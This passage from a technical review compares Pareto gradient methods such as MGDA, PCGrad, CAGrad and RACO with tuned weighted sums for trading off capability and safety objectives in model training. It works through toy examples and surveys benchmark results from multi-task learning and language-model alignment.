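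## How do Pareto gradient methods choose each update?

At every step, Pareto gradient methods compute separate gradients for the capability and safety losses, then look for an update that lowers both. They treat the two objectives alike, whereas projection methods restrict capability updates to protect safety.

### When one step can improve both objectives

Let $g_1$ be the gradient of the capability loss and $g_2$ the gradient of the safety loss. A small step $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta d$ lowers loss $i$ by about $\eta\, g_i \cdot d$. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines two gradients as conflicting when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, which means that $g_1 \cdot g_2 < 0$. When the gradients conflict, a small step in the direction that lowers one loss fastest raises the other.

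Suppose that

$$g_1 = (4,\ 0), \qquad g_2 = (-1,\ 1)$$

The two gradients have a dot product of $-4$ and are 135 degrees apart. Their plain average is $(1.5, 0.5)$. A step in the opposite direction to this average lowers the capability loss at a rate of 6 but raises the safety loss at a rate of 1, because the capability gradient is almost three times as long as the safety gradient and dominates the average.

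A better step exists here, since any $d$ that has a positive dot product with both gradients lowers both losses. There is no such $d$ only if

$$\lambda g_1 + (1-\lambda)\, g_2 = 0 \quad \text{for some } \lambda \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

A point where this holds is Pareto-stationary. With two objectives, this means the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero.

### MGDA takes the shortest combination

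The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri introduced in 2012, looks for the direction that does most for whichever loss improves least, with a charge for long steps:

$$\max_d\; \min_i\; g_i \cdot d - \tfrac12 \|d\|^2$$

Solving for $d$ directly is impractical because it has as many entries as the model has parameters. But the smaller of $g_1 \cdot d$ and $g_2 \cdot d$ equals the minimum of $g_\lambda \cdot d$ over all weighted averages $g_\lambda = \lambda g_1 + (1-\lambda) g_2$. Swapping the maximum over $d$ and the minimum over $\lambda$ leaves the answer unchanged. For a fixed $\lambda$, the best $d$ is $g_\lambda$, which gives an objective value of $\tfrac12\|g_\lambda\|^2$. So the problem reduces to finding a single number, the $\lambda$ that makes $g_\lambda$ shortest.

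The weighted averages form the straight line between the tips of the two gradients (with more objectives, their convex hull), and MGDA uses the point on it nearest the origin. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, applied the method to deep networks and give the solution for two objectives:

$$\lambda = \frac{(g_2 - g_1)\cdot g_2}{\|g_1 - g_2\|^2}, \quad \text{cut off at 0 and 1}$$

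In the example, $\lambda = 6/26 \approx 0.23$ and $d \approx (0.154, 0.769)$. Both losses fall at a rate of 0.615.

This works in general because $d$ is the shortest vector on the line, so moving from $d$ toward either gradient cannot make it shorter. That requires $(g_i - d)\cdot d \geq 0$, or

$$g_i \cdot d \geq \|d\|^2$$

Each loss therefore falls at a rate of at least $\|d\|^2$. If $d = 0$, the model is at a Pareto-stationary point and MGDA stops.

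The shortest vector tends to lie close to the shorter gradient. *Elastic Multi-Gradient Descent for Parallel Continual Learning* (2024) shows that MGDA always gives the smaller of two gradients the larger weight. In the example, multiplying the safety loss by 0.1, which changes only its units, raises the weight on safety from 0.77 to 0.975 and reduces the rate at which capability improves from 0.615 to 0.0095. An objective that has almost converged also has a small gradient, so it can slow progress on the other objective.

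Some later methods, including GAPO, rescale the gradients before computing the weights. *MGDA-Decoupled* (2026), which adapts MGDA to DPO, points out that giving all the gradients equal length hides which objectives have already converged. It computes the weights from gradients normalized by their losses, then applies those weights to the original gradients.

### PCGrad projects each gradient away from the other

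Yu and colleagues' method, projecting conflicting gradients (PCGrad), uses the projection from the previous section in both directions whenever the gradients conflict, then adds the results:

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\, g_2 = (2,\ 2), \qquad g_2' = g_2 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|^2}\, g_1 = (0,\ 1)$$

The sum is $(2, 3)$, which lowers the capability loss at a rate of 8 and the safety loss at a rate of 1. Adding the original gradients would have lowered the capability loss at a rate of 12 but raised the safety loss at a rate of 2. In general, with conflicting gradients at an angle $\phi$, PCGrad lowers loss $i$ at a rate of $\|g_i\|^2 \sin^2\phi$. PCGrad favours the objective with the larger gradient, whereas MGDA favours the one with the smaller gradient.

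The method needs to project both gradients. *NeuronGuard* (2026), which fine-tunes language models on user data while protecting safety, projects only one. It chooses which one at random at each step so that the same objective isn't compromised every time. If we then add the two gradients in the example, projecting the capability gradient lowers the capability loss at a rate of 4 and the safety loss at a rate of 2. Projecting the safety gradient instead lowers the capability loss at a rate of 16 but raises the safety loss at a rate of 3. Averaged over the two choices, the safety loss rises at a rate of 0.5.

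Yu and colleagues argue that conflict between gradients does the most damage when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply. Training then bounces between the walls of a steep valley instead of moving along its floor. They prove two theorems about PCGrad with two objectives. Let $M$ be an upper bound on how fast the gradient of the summed loss can change. If both losses are convex and the learning rate is at most $1/M$, PCGrad converges either to the minimum of the summed loss or to a point where the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. The second theorem gives conditions under which one PCGrad step gives a lower summed loss than one ordinary gradient step, including strong conflict, sharp curvature and a learning rate that works out to at least $2/M$. The theorems therefore never cover the same learning rate, and PCGrad's proved advantage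 applies only to steps long enough for ordinary gradient descent to overshoot.

### Stopping at a point nobody chose

MGDA stops at any Pareto-stationary point, and Sener and Koltun note that such a point need not be Pareto-optimal. The limited model from earlier sections, which makes each half of a response detailed with probability $p$, gives an example. At $p = 0.2$, it scores 0.29 on helpfulness and 0.65 on safety. A small increase in $p$ improves helpfulness but reduces safety, and a small decrease does the opposite, so MGDA would stay there. A fully cautious model, at $p = 0$, is better on both, with scores of 0.30 and 0.90, but reaching it from $p = 0.2$ means first losing some helpfulness.

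Even when every stationary point is Pareto-optimal, which one training reaches depends on where it starts. The two parabolas have their optima at $\theta = 1$ for capability and $\theta = -1$ for safety, and their gradients oppose each other everywhere between these points. MGDA approaches 1 if it starts at $\theta = 3$, approaches $-1$ if it starts at $-3$, and doesn't move if it starts at 0.5. PCGrad with a learning rate of 0.1 goes from 3 to about 0.98 and stops there. Minimizing the equally weighted sum leads to 0 from every starting point.

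This means the balance between capability and safety can depend on the model's state before training. A model that already refuses too much could be Pareto-stationary, in which case MGDA would not update it.

### CAGrad stays close to the average

Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) avoids arbitrary stopping points by tying each update to the average gradient $g_0$. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, choose the update that does most for the worst-off loss within a limited distance of $g_0$:

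$$\max_d\; \min_i\; g_i \cdot d \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|d - g_0\| \leq c\,\|g_0\|$$

The solution is the average gradient plus a correction of fixed length,

$$d = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{g_p}{\|g_p\|}, \qquad g_p = p_1 g_1 + p_2 g_2$$

where the correction weights $p_1$ and $p_2$ add up to 1 and minimize $g_p \cdot g_0 + c\|g_0\|\|g_p\|$. At $c = 0$ this is ordinary gradient descent, and as $c$ grows the direction approaches MGDA's.

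In the example with $c = 0.5$, the whole correction goes to safety. The table compares the four updates, which differ in length, so the signs of the two rates and the balance between them matter more than their size.

| Update | Direction | Fall in capability loss | Fall in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (1.5, 0.5) | 6 | −1 |
| MGDA | (0.154, 0.769) | 0.615 | 0.615 |
| PCGrad | (2, 3) | 8 | 1 |
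| CAGrad, $c = 0.5$ | (0.94, 1.06) | 3.76 | 0.12 |

CAGrad does not always improve both losses. With $c = 0.4$ in the same example, the safety loss still rises at a rate of about 0.1.

If $c$ is below 1, the correction is shorter than $g_0$ and cannot reverse it. Every small enough step therefore lowers the average loss, and Liu and colleagues prove that training converges to a stationary point of that average. They also ran the methods from five starting points on a two-parameter problem with a steep valley. Ordinary gradient descent got stuck from two of them. MGDA and PCGrad always reached the Pareto set, but where they reached it depended on the starting point.

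### RACO adds user weights and a clip

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, adapt CAGrad to language models. Their method, RACO, gives each objective its own DPO loss, so it needs no reward models, and it replaces the plain average with the user's weights:

$$g_0 = w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2$$

The weights favour one objective, but the correction helps whichever loss is improving least, often the one the user cares less about. Chen and colleagues give an example with weights of 0.05 and 0.95 in which CAGrad puts 69% of the correction on the first objective, and the correction points partly against $g_0$, with a cosine of $-0.46$.

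RACO limits each correction weight to the user's weight for that objective:

$$\tilde p_i = \min\{p_i,\ w_i\}$$

It then rescales the correction to its usual length, $c\|g_0\|$. In the example, the correction weights change from (0.69, 0.31) to (0.05, 0.31), and the cosine rises to 0.98. The table shows the losses after 100 steps.

| Method | First loss (weight 0.05) | Second loss (weight 0.95) | Weighted loss |
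|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Plain weighted sum | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RACO | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Clipping reduced the weighted loss faster than CAGrad did. Chen and colleagues prove that it should, because with two objectives clipping increases the guaranteed improvement at each step where it changes the update direction. But the plain weighted sum ended with the lowest weighted loss. None of the three final models dominates another, so the example shows different trade-offs rather than a better Pareto front.

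Clipping also has no effect in the most extreme case, when the correction goes entirely to one objective, because rescaling restores exactly the length that clipping removed. For example, with the gradients (4, 0) and $(-1, 1)$ and $c = 0.4$, the whole correction still goes to safety even if the user gives safety a weight of only 0.2.

### What RACO's convergence theorem implies

Let $L_w = w_1L_1 + w_2L_2$ be the weighted loss, and let $\ell_w$ limit how fast its gradient can change. Chen and colleagues prove that if $\eta \leq 1/\ell_w$ and $c < 1$, then

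$$\min_{t<T}\, \|\nabla L_w(\theta_t)\|^2 \leq \frac{2L_w(\theta_0)}{\eta\,(1-c^2)\,T}$$

Any point that training converges to is therefore stationary for the weighted loss, and so also Pareto-stationary. The theorem assumes exact gradients, but the experiments use gradients estimated from small batches of data. Chen and colleagues also state that the theorem does not guarantee Pareto optimality.

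The theorem is evidence that RACO respects the user's weights, as Chen and colleagues say, but a plain weighted sum converges to the same kind of point. If $L_w$ has only one stationary point, the two methods end with the same model. RACO also lowers $L_w$ at every step, so it is no better at settling in the non-convex regions that a weighted sum misses. The theorem's bound is also looser for RACO. At $c = 0.8$, which Chen and colleagues used for two of their models, it allows 2.8 times as many steps as at $c = 0$.

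If RACO produces a better front in an experiment, there must therefore be another explanation. RACO may reach a different local minimum or make faster progress before training stops. Its models may also do better on the test scores, which differ from the losses in the theorem. Any of these would be useful, but a developer might get some of the same benefit from the weighted sum by tuning its learning rate or training for longer.

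### RACO on BeaverTails

Chen and colleagues trained the base and instruction-tuned 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Gemma-3 on the helpfulness and harmlessness labels from BeaverTails, using five weightings of the two objectives. They compared RACO with a plain weighted sum of the two DPO losses, which is RACO with $c = 0$, and with AMoPO, which adapts the weights of its preference losses. The reward and cost models from Safe RLHF scored the responses.

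RACO gave a better Pareto front than the baselines on all four models. On Qwen3-4B-Base and Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, it was the only method that consistently improved one objective without worsening the other. When harmlessness had a high weight, RACO scored slightly lower than the baselines on harmlessness but much higher on helpfulness.

GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, then compared the methods' responses. The table gives RACO's win rates against the two baselines, lower figure first.

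| Weight on helpfulness | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Base | Gemma-3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 63.9%, 78.9% | 43.4%, 57.8% | 45.8%, 47.6% |
| 0.5 | 50.6%, 59.0% | 49.4%, 64.5% | 47.0%, 48.8% |
| 0.8 | 53.0%, 66.3% | 53.6%, 54.2% | 54.8%, 63.9% |

On Gemma-3-4B-Base, RACO won 59% and 71% of comparisons against its two baselines at equal weights, and 70% and 77% at a helpfulness weight of 0.8. On Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, it won less than half of its comparisons against each baseline at the two lower helpfulness weights.

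All these figures are multiples of 1/166, which suggests that each comes from at most 166 judgments. The margin of error would then be at least eight percentage points, so all of RACO's losses and its narrower wins could be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the judge's preference for harmlessness. But a helpfulness weight of 0.2 also puts harmlessness first, so the judge's preference roughly matches the user's. A shortfall at that weight, if it is real, would mean that RACO still gave helpfulness too much influence. Chen and colleagues also chose $c$ separately for different models, from 0.4 to 0.8, while the weighted sum has no such setting.

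### Steering to a chosen trade-off

A developer can also specify a trade-off in terms of the losses themselves. In Pareto multi-task learning, Lin and colleagues draw several rays from the origin on a plot of the two losses. Each ray defines a region containing the points closer in angle to it than to any other ray. The method trains one model per region, and first moves the model into its region. Like MGDA, it then looks for steps that lower every loss, but these steps must also keep the model in its region. Lin and colleagues show that each update is equivalent to a step on a weighted sum of the losses, with weights that change during training.

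The rays spread the models along the front, including its non-convex parts, but a model can finish anywhere in its region. Mahapatra and Rajan add that the second phase is not guaranteed to keep the model in its region, and that the number of rays needed grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

Their own method, exact Pareto optimal search, aims for a particular ray. The user gives preferences $r_1$ and $r_2$, and the method looks for a Pareto-optimal model with

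$$r_1 L_1 = r_2 L_2$$

If the preference weight on safety is three times that on capability, the safety loss should end at a third of the capability loss. A Chebyshev score with an ideal loss of zero has the same target, so the target can lie in a non-convex region of the Pareto front.

Steps that lower both losses may never reach the target. Suppose both losses are 1 and the chosen point on the front has a capability loss of 1.1. The capability loss has to rise, and MGDA never allows that. Exact Pareto optimal search therefore starts in a balance mode, which moves the pair of losses toward the ray even if one of them gets worse. From $(1, 1)$, the nearest point on the ray is $(1.2, 0.4)$, so the method looks for a step that raises the capability loss by 0.2 for every 0.6 that it takes off the safety loss. With the gradients from the example, that step is

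$$d = 0.125\,g_1 + 0.55\,g_2 = (-0.05,\ 0.55)$$

Once the losses are close to the ray, the method switches to a descent mode that lowers both in proportion until it reaches the front. If training starts on the front, a variant of the balance mode moves along the front to the chosen point.

Mahapatra and Rajan prove convergence from a random start under mild assumptions, but only to a model that is Pareto-optimal among its neighbours. The ray may also not intersect the Pareto front. The developer must express the preference as a ratio of losses, and no one can tell from such a ratio, or from a threshold on a learned cost, how often a language model will give a dangerous answer.

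### Noisy gradients and extra computation

All these methods depend on the angle between two gradients, which a training run can only estimate from a small batch of examples. In a model with billions of parameters, the noise in two separate estimates is likely to be nearly perpendicular, which makes a conflict between the gradients look smaller than it is. Suppose the true gradients have length 1 and point in exactly opposite directions, and each estimate adds independent noise of length 3. The cosine between the estimates is then $-0.1$ instead of $-1$. PCGrad therefore removes very little from each estimate, and its update is 1.1 times the sum of the two noise terms. Yu and colleagues say that noise keeps PCGrad from getting stuck where the gradients are exactly opposed, but in this example the noise moves it in a random direction.

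Noise also biases MGDA, because the weights depend on the same noisy gradients that they multiply. *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (2022) develops a version that provably converges despite the noise. *Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap* (2026) improves the known convergence rates with a proof by AI.

A single angle for the whole model can also hide conflict by averaging over parts that behave differently. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) found that most of the capability lost in safety training came from updating a small group of attention heads, the components that pass information between words. Skipping those heads preserved more capability without making the model less safe. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) applies MGDA separately to groups of parameters.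 This handles local conflicts, but training can stop too early. If the gradients are $(4, -1)$ and $(-1, 4)$ and each parameter is its own group, the two objectives conflict in both groups and the update is zero, even though a step against $(1, 1)$ would lower both losses.

Pareto gradient methods need a separate backward pass (the computation that produces a gradient from a loss) for each objective, while a weighted sum adds the losses first and needs only one. Sener and Koltun estimate that MGDA roughly multiplies training time by the number of objectives. Their faster version, MGDA-UB, compares gradients at the output of the shared part of the network, which takes one pass. It suits networks with a separate output section for each task, but a language model usually produces its helpful and its safe answers through the same output. Liu and colleagues speed up CAGrad by computing separate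 gradients for only a few objectives at each step, which helps with 50 tasks but not with two. For capability and safety, the extra pass could take about as much compute as a second weighted-sum run with a different weight.

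## Do Pareto gradient methods beat a tuned weighted sum in multi-task learning?

Calculating a separate gradient for each objective at every step is worth the extra compute only if it gives a better model than a well-tuned weighted sum. Researchers in multi-task learning have disagreed since 2022 about whether it does, mostly using vision and translation benchmarks.

### Early gains and later doubts

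The papers that introduced gradient methods usually reported gains over a plain sum of the losses. A common test is CelebA, a set of 200,000 face photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels, each treated as a task. In 2018, Sener and Koltun reported an average error of 8.25% for MGDA and 9.62% for the sum.

Two studies did not find such gains. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared gradient methods with an equally weighted sum of the losses. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tuned the weights as well. They also collected the CelebA errors that different papers had reported, including the papers that introduced two other methods, GradDrop and IMTL.

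| Paper | Sum of losses | MGDA | PCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sener and Koltun | 9.62% | 8.25% | – |
| Yu and colleagues | – | 8.95% | 8.69% |
| GradDrop paper | 8.71% | 10.82% | 8.72% |
| IMTL paper | 9.99% | 9.96% | 10.01% |
| Kurin and colleagues | 9.1% | 9.78% | 9.07% |
| Xin and colleagues | 9.23% | 9.53% | 9.35% |

MGDA's error varies by 2.6 points from paper to paper, which is more than the gap between the best and worst methods in any one paper. Xin and colleagues suspect that researchers tuned their baselines poorly. Many of the figures also resemble validation scores, which look too good if researchers use the same data to decide when to stop training.

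### Gradient methods as regularization

Kurin and colleagues tested the methods on two overlapping handwritten digits (Multi-MNIST), CelebA, street scenes (Cityscapes) and sets of 10 and 50 simulated robot tasks (Meta-World). On CelebA, they tried three strengths of weight penalty for each method, ran each method three times and added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. No method consistently beat the equally weighted sum on any benchmark. PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the sum on CelebA, but only 30% longer on Cityscapes. With 50 robot tasks, one run took about 15 hours with the sum and more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA.

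The researchers think gradient methods help mainly by reducing overfitting. MGDA and PCGrad can stop where the summed loss could still fall, much like stopping training early. When the researchers removed dropout and weight penalties on CelebA, the gradient methods began to overfit later than the sum, but the sum did equally well if training stopped sooner. They call their explanation partial and accept that more tuning might help some of the methods.

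The Cityscapes result is weak evidence about how well a method trades off tasks, because Kurin and colleagues allowed a different checkpoint for each metric. A method could therefore score well on every task without producing any single model that balanced them.

### Under-tuned baselines

Xin and colleagues traced a whole Pareto front for a model that translates English into French and Chinese. They chose a small model, with 120 million parameters, so that the two translation tasks would compete. They trained 54 weighted-sum models, one for each combination of nine sampling rates and six learning rates. They gave the gradient methods the same number of training steps and the same choice of learning rates, and the best models from these methods were all on the weighted sum's front. In most runs, the weights that the gradient methods gave the two tasks barely changed during training, so the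 methods behaved like a weighted sum with weights that the researchers had not chosen.

The choice of weights mattered more when the second language was Romanian, which had 610,000 examples compared with 41 million for French. Weights near 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best test results on both languages. The gradient methods ended up with nearly equal weights and did worse. This counts against the regularization explanation, because overfitting to the small Romanian dataset was the main problem and the gradient methods did not prevent it.

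Making the model larger was also a better use of the extra computation than MGDA. MGDA cut training speed from 11.5 steps per second to 4.8, while a weighted-sum model with four times as many layers ran at 5.5 steps per second and had a better Pareto front.

Repeating each run with several random seeds does not make up for poor tuning. Xin and colleagues simulated researchers who each try only three learning rates. The results varied six to seven times as much with the choice of rates as with the random seed. So even when results differ little between seeds, a method can appear better only because it was run with a better learning rate.

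### Different step sizes

Gradient methods also change the length of each update. With the gradients $(4, 0)$ and $(-1, 1)$ from the previous section, PCGrad's update is 4.6 times as long as MGDA's. If both methods use plain gradient descent with the same learning rate, comparing their results can't separate the effect of a better direction from that of a better step size.

*Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019) points out that scaling a task's gradient is the same as scaling its learning rate under plain gradient descent, but not under Adam, which divides by the recent size of the gradient. Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023) showed in *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* that Adam is partly insensitive to the scale of the losses. If only one task trains a parameter, multiplying that task's loss by 10 multiplies both the gradient and the divisor by 10, so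 the update stays the same. On shared parameters, the relative sizes of the losses still matter.

Elich and colleagues then reran the steep-valley problem from the CAGrad paper. The original experiment used Adam with a learning rate of 0.001, and with that rate the plain sum sometimes got stuck. At 0.1, the sum reached the lowest average loss from every starting point within 709 steps, and CAGrad within 802. The optimizer also changed the ranking on real data. In one Cityscapes comparison, CAGrad was best with ordinary momentum, but a method that only reweights the losses was best with Adam.

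They also found that gradients can conflict more between examples of the same task than between tasks. Tasks differed mainly in the size of their gradients, which a weight can correct. Reducing conflict also may not help on new data. *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (2024) found that conflict predictably harms optimization but has no clear link to generalization.

### What a tie can show

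Xin and colleagues conclude that weighted-sum solutions include everything the other methods can find. Their experiments support this for the points those methods reached, but do not show that a weighted sum covers the whole front, because the methods could all have missed the same compromise. The fronts they plotted also involved only two tasks, and in the linear model that Hu and colleagues analyzed, a weighted sum misses parts of the front only when there are three or more tasks.

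Benchmarks with many tasks usually rank methods by average performance, which is a weighted sum. In the three-response example, such a benchmark would rank a method that finds only $A$ above one that finds the compromise $B$, even if the user wants $B$. So although the ties on CelebA are good evidence about average accuracy, they are weak evidence about how well the methods balance the tasks.

### Training on the larger task first

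Changing the dataset weights during training can beat every fixed weighting when one dataset is much smaller than the other. Choi, Xin and colleagues (2023), in *Order Matters in the Presence of Dataset Imbalance for Multilingual Learning*, trained a translation model on French for 400,000 steps and then on French and Romanian together for 50,000. They compared this schedule with fixed mixtures trained for the same total number of steps, using nine sampling rates for each method. The two-stage models achieved better trade-offs than the fixed-weight front, with much better Romanian translation and only a limited loss in French. Results were similar with Hindi in place of Romanian.

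With fixed weights, the model repeats the small dataset too often while it is still learning from the large one. The best fixed mixture for Romanian drew 40% of its examples from that language, so the model passed through the Romanian data about 300 times. The best two-stage run used 50%, but only in the short second stage, so it made about 42 passes. Learning French first also gave the model a better starting point for Romanian.

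Choi and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations for the two-stage method's gain. The second stage restarts the learning-rate schedule, but restarting it during fixed-weight training did not produce the same gain. Increasing dropout did not either. Training only on Romanian in the second stage made the model forget French and left it worse at Romanian than training on both. The two-stage method brought no improvement when both datasets were large, as with French and Chinese.

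This is good evidence that schedules can reach trade-offs that fixed weights do not, but the cause is overfitting rather than a non-convex front. On the training data, the two-stage models did worse on Romanian. The guarantee for weighted sums covers only the training losses, so another method can still do better on new data.

The method also worked at a larger scale. Choi and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model first on English alone and then on all five languages. The method did best in four of the five. The comparison used one fixed mixture, chosen in smaller experiments, because tracing a full front would have taken too much compute.

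### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) compared weighted sums with ten other methods on three vision datasets. The table shows, for some of the methods, the average change in performance relative to training a separate network for each task.

| Method | NuScenes (driving) | Cityscapes | NYUv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | −1.14% | −10.62% | −0.97% |
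| Best of 20 weightings | +0.44% | +1.42% | +6.73% |
| MGDA | −5.57% | −22.88% | −0.11% |
| PCGrad | −4.41% | −10.07% | +1.04% |
| FairGrad | −0.67% | −0.65% | +6.35% |
| Smooth Chebyshev | −1.35% | −4.92% | +0.29% |
| AutoScale | +0.37% | +0.03% | +5.67% |

Searched weights had the best average on all three datasets, while equal weights did poorly. The weighted sum's result is the best of 20 runs, which favours it if the other methods had fewer attempts. FairGrad, a newer gradient method, came close to searched weights on NYUv2, and the tasks that got worse declined by a total of 1.04% with FairGrad, compared with 3.29% with searched weights. The smooth Chebyshev score improved performance by only 0.29% on NYUv2, compared with 8.54% in its own paper, which also suggests that results depend heavily on the set-up.

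The search also took a lot of compute. One NuScenes run takes 156 hours, so 20 runs take over 3,000 hours. FairGrad takes about 2.7 times as long per step as a weighted sum but beat equal weights on all three datasets, so it may be the better choice for a developer who has compute for only one run. AutoScale needs even less compute because it spends only the first fifth of a run finding weights that balance the tasks' gradients, then keeps those weights fixed.

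For language models, the answer seems to depend on the stage of training. In *PiKE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with up to 1 billion parameters on several languages or kinds of text. The gradients from these sources rarely conflicted, so PCGrad had little to correct and performed much like plain mixing. Adjusting the mixture during training worked better. For a 750-million-parameter model, it raised average accuracy by 3.4% over DoReMi, which uses a smaller model to choose fixed weights.

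Gradient methods have done better in reinforcement learning. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics and chat, whose gradients often conflicted. Their method applies PCGrad separately to each module of the network. The table gives average benchmark scores. The three-task runs add instruction following.

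| Model and tasks | Equal mixing | PCGrad on the whole model | PCGrad by module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, two tasks | 25.9 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, two tasks | 40.4 | 44.2 | 44.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three tasks | 27.3 | 30.3 | 32.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, three tasks | 44.6 | 43.0 | 45.0 |

One chat benchmark, AlpacaEval, accounts for about two thirds of the 4.5-point gain on Qwen with two tasks. The gain almost disappears with three tasks because adding instruction-following data improved equal mixing so much. The main comparison used equal shares of each task and the same learning rate throughout. These results show that PCGrad can beat an untuned mixture in reinforcement learning, but not whether it would beat a tuned one.

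Weak baselines remain common. *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026), for example, compares its new method with seven others at their default settings. But some applied researchers have accepted the case for weighted sums. *AHA* (2025), a paper on detecting highlights in video, cites the comparison studies to justify its fixed weights.

The evidence now favours a tuned weighted sum over older gradient methods such as MGDA and PCGrad in supervised multi-task learning. Newer methods can improve on equal weights. Adjusting the mixture during training is best supported when the datasets are unbalanced or training is too short for every task to converge.

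### What carries over to safety

Training a model to be both capable and safe involves the same tuning burden. Trying nine relative weights for each extra objective takes 9 runs with two objectives, 81 with three and 6,561 with five, before any tuning of the learning rate. Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, found that the best weights were rarely equal, but that weights which worked well in a small vision model often worked well in a larger one. A developer could therefore save compute by searching for weights on a small model, though Bai and colleagues found that the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness can change with model size.

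The best weights also depend on the scale of the losses. On Cityscapes, one loss was about ten times as large as the other, and Xin and colleagues trained most of their best models with a weight below 0.2 on the larger loss. Two DPO losses both start at $\log 2$, because the policy is initially identical to the reference model. Equal weights are therefore a more reasonable starting point for combining two DPO losses than for combining DPO with supervised fine-tuning.

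Safety data are often scarce, so the result from Choi and colleagues suggests training on capability first and then on capability and safety together. None of their experiments measured safety.

The results apply less well when both objectives score the same response, because a larger network can reduce the competition between French and Romanian but not a conflict between two labels for one response.

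Suppose helpfulness labels prefer response $y_1$ and harmlessness labels prefer $y_2$. Let $m$ be $\beta$ times the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of $y_1$ relative to that of $y_2$. The two DPO losses and their gradients are

$$-\log\sigma(m),\quad -\log\sigma(-m); \qquad -\sigma(-m)\,\nabla m,\quad \sigma(m)\,\nabla m$$

The gradients point in exactly opposite directions whatever the model's size, so MGDA and PCGrad make no update from this pair alone. A weighted sum with weight $w$ on helpfulness keeps training until $\sigma(m) = w$, so the developer can set the compromise by choosing $w$. Other pairs in the batch can still move the model, so how much the methods differ depends on how often the labels conflict. Developers can measure this before training, as Tsoi and Dönmez did.

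## Which methods do best when language models are trained for helpfulness and harmlessness?

No method has consistently performed best. The published experiments use different models, rewards and baselines, and a method that does well in one can fail in another. Lu and Jiang ran the broadest comparison, testing nine existing algorithms and one of their own on mathematics and instruction following. On four more datasets, including one for safety, they tested only equal fixed weights and their own method.

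### Interference between objectives

On mathematics problems from the MATH-500 set, the model earned one reward for a correct answer, one for "clarity" (laying out its steps in order) and one for conciseness (giving a response shorter than the average of all responses so far in that training run). Lu and Jiang define cross-objective interference as one objective falling well below its peak while another keeps improving. They trained three models with each of the ten methods, and 19 of the 30 runs showed interference, with accuracy as the objective that fell each time. Of these 19 runs, 18 used one of two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B and one used Qwen3-1.7B.

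Reinforcement learning can be unstable even with a single reward, so the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B was also trained on accuracy alone. It reached 53.5% accuracy, compared with 35.9% when trained on all three objectives with equal weights. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from adding the other objectives. Even with all three, accuracy rose far above its starting point of 2%.

The conciseness reward probably caused much of the loss in accuracy. When the model trained on that reward alone, it learned to write responses about two tokens long and got every problem wrong. With all three rewards, its responses shrank from 989 tokens to 113. The threshold for earning the reward also drops as responses get shorter, so the reward always favors shortening them further. Accuracy held up better where responses stayed longer. Qwen3-8B still used about 650 tokens at the end of training, and its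 accuracy rose from 31% to 80%. Qwen2.5-7B ended at about 100 tokens, and its accuracy fell from a peak of 67% to 51%.

This was hard to predict from the gradients. On the three models that Lu and Jiang checked, the cosines between the objectives' gradients were mostly zero or slightly positive, so methods that resolve gradient conflict had little to correct. Noise in the gradients could have hidden some conflict, but the result is consistent with the weak performance of MGDA, whose accuracy on one model fell 42 points from its peak.

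### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang explain interference by looking at how one training step changes each reward. Let $R(y)$ be the combined reward for response $y$. A small step with a KL penalty changes the policy from $p(y)$ to

$$p^+(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{\eta R(y)}}{Z} \approx p(y)\,\big(1 + \eta\,(R(y) - \bar R)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and $\bar R$ is the average combined reward. Multiplying by the reward $r_m$ for one objective and summing over all responses gives

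$$\mathbb{E}_{p^+}[r_m] - \mathbb{E}_p[r_m] \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, R)$$

An objective therefore improves if the responses that score well overall also tend to score well on that objective. With a weighted sum, the covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, R) = w_m\,\mathrm{Var}(r_m) + \sum_{j\neq m} w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$$

If nearly all responses get the same reward on a hard objective, that reward has little variance, and a negative correlation with the reward on an easier objective can outweigh that variance.

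Their example has a policy that gives only two responses, one good and one bad for a particular objective. If the bad one has probability $p$, the covariance is

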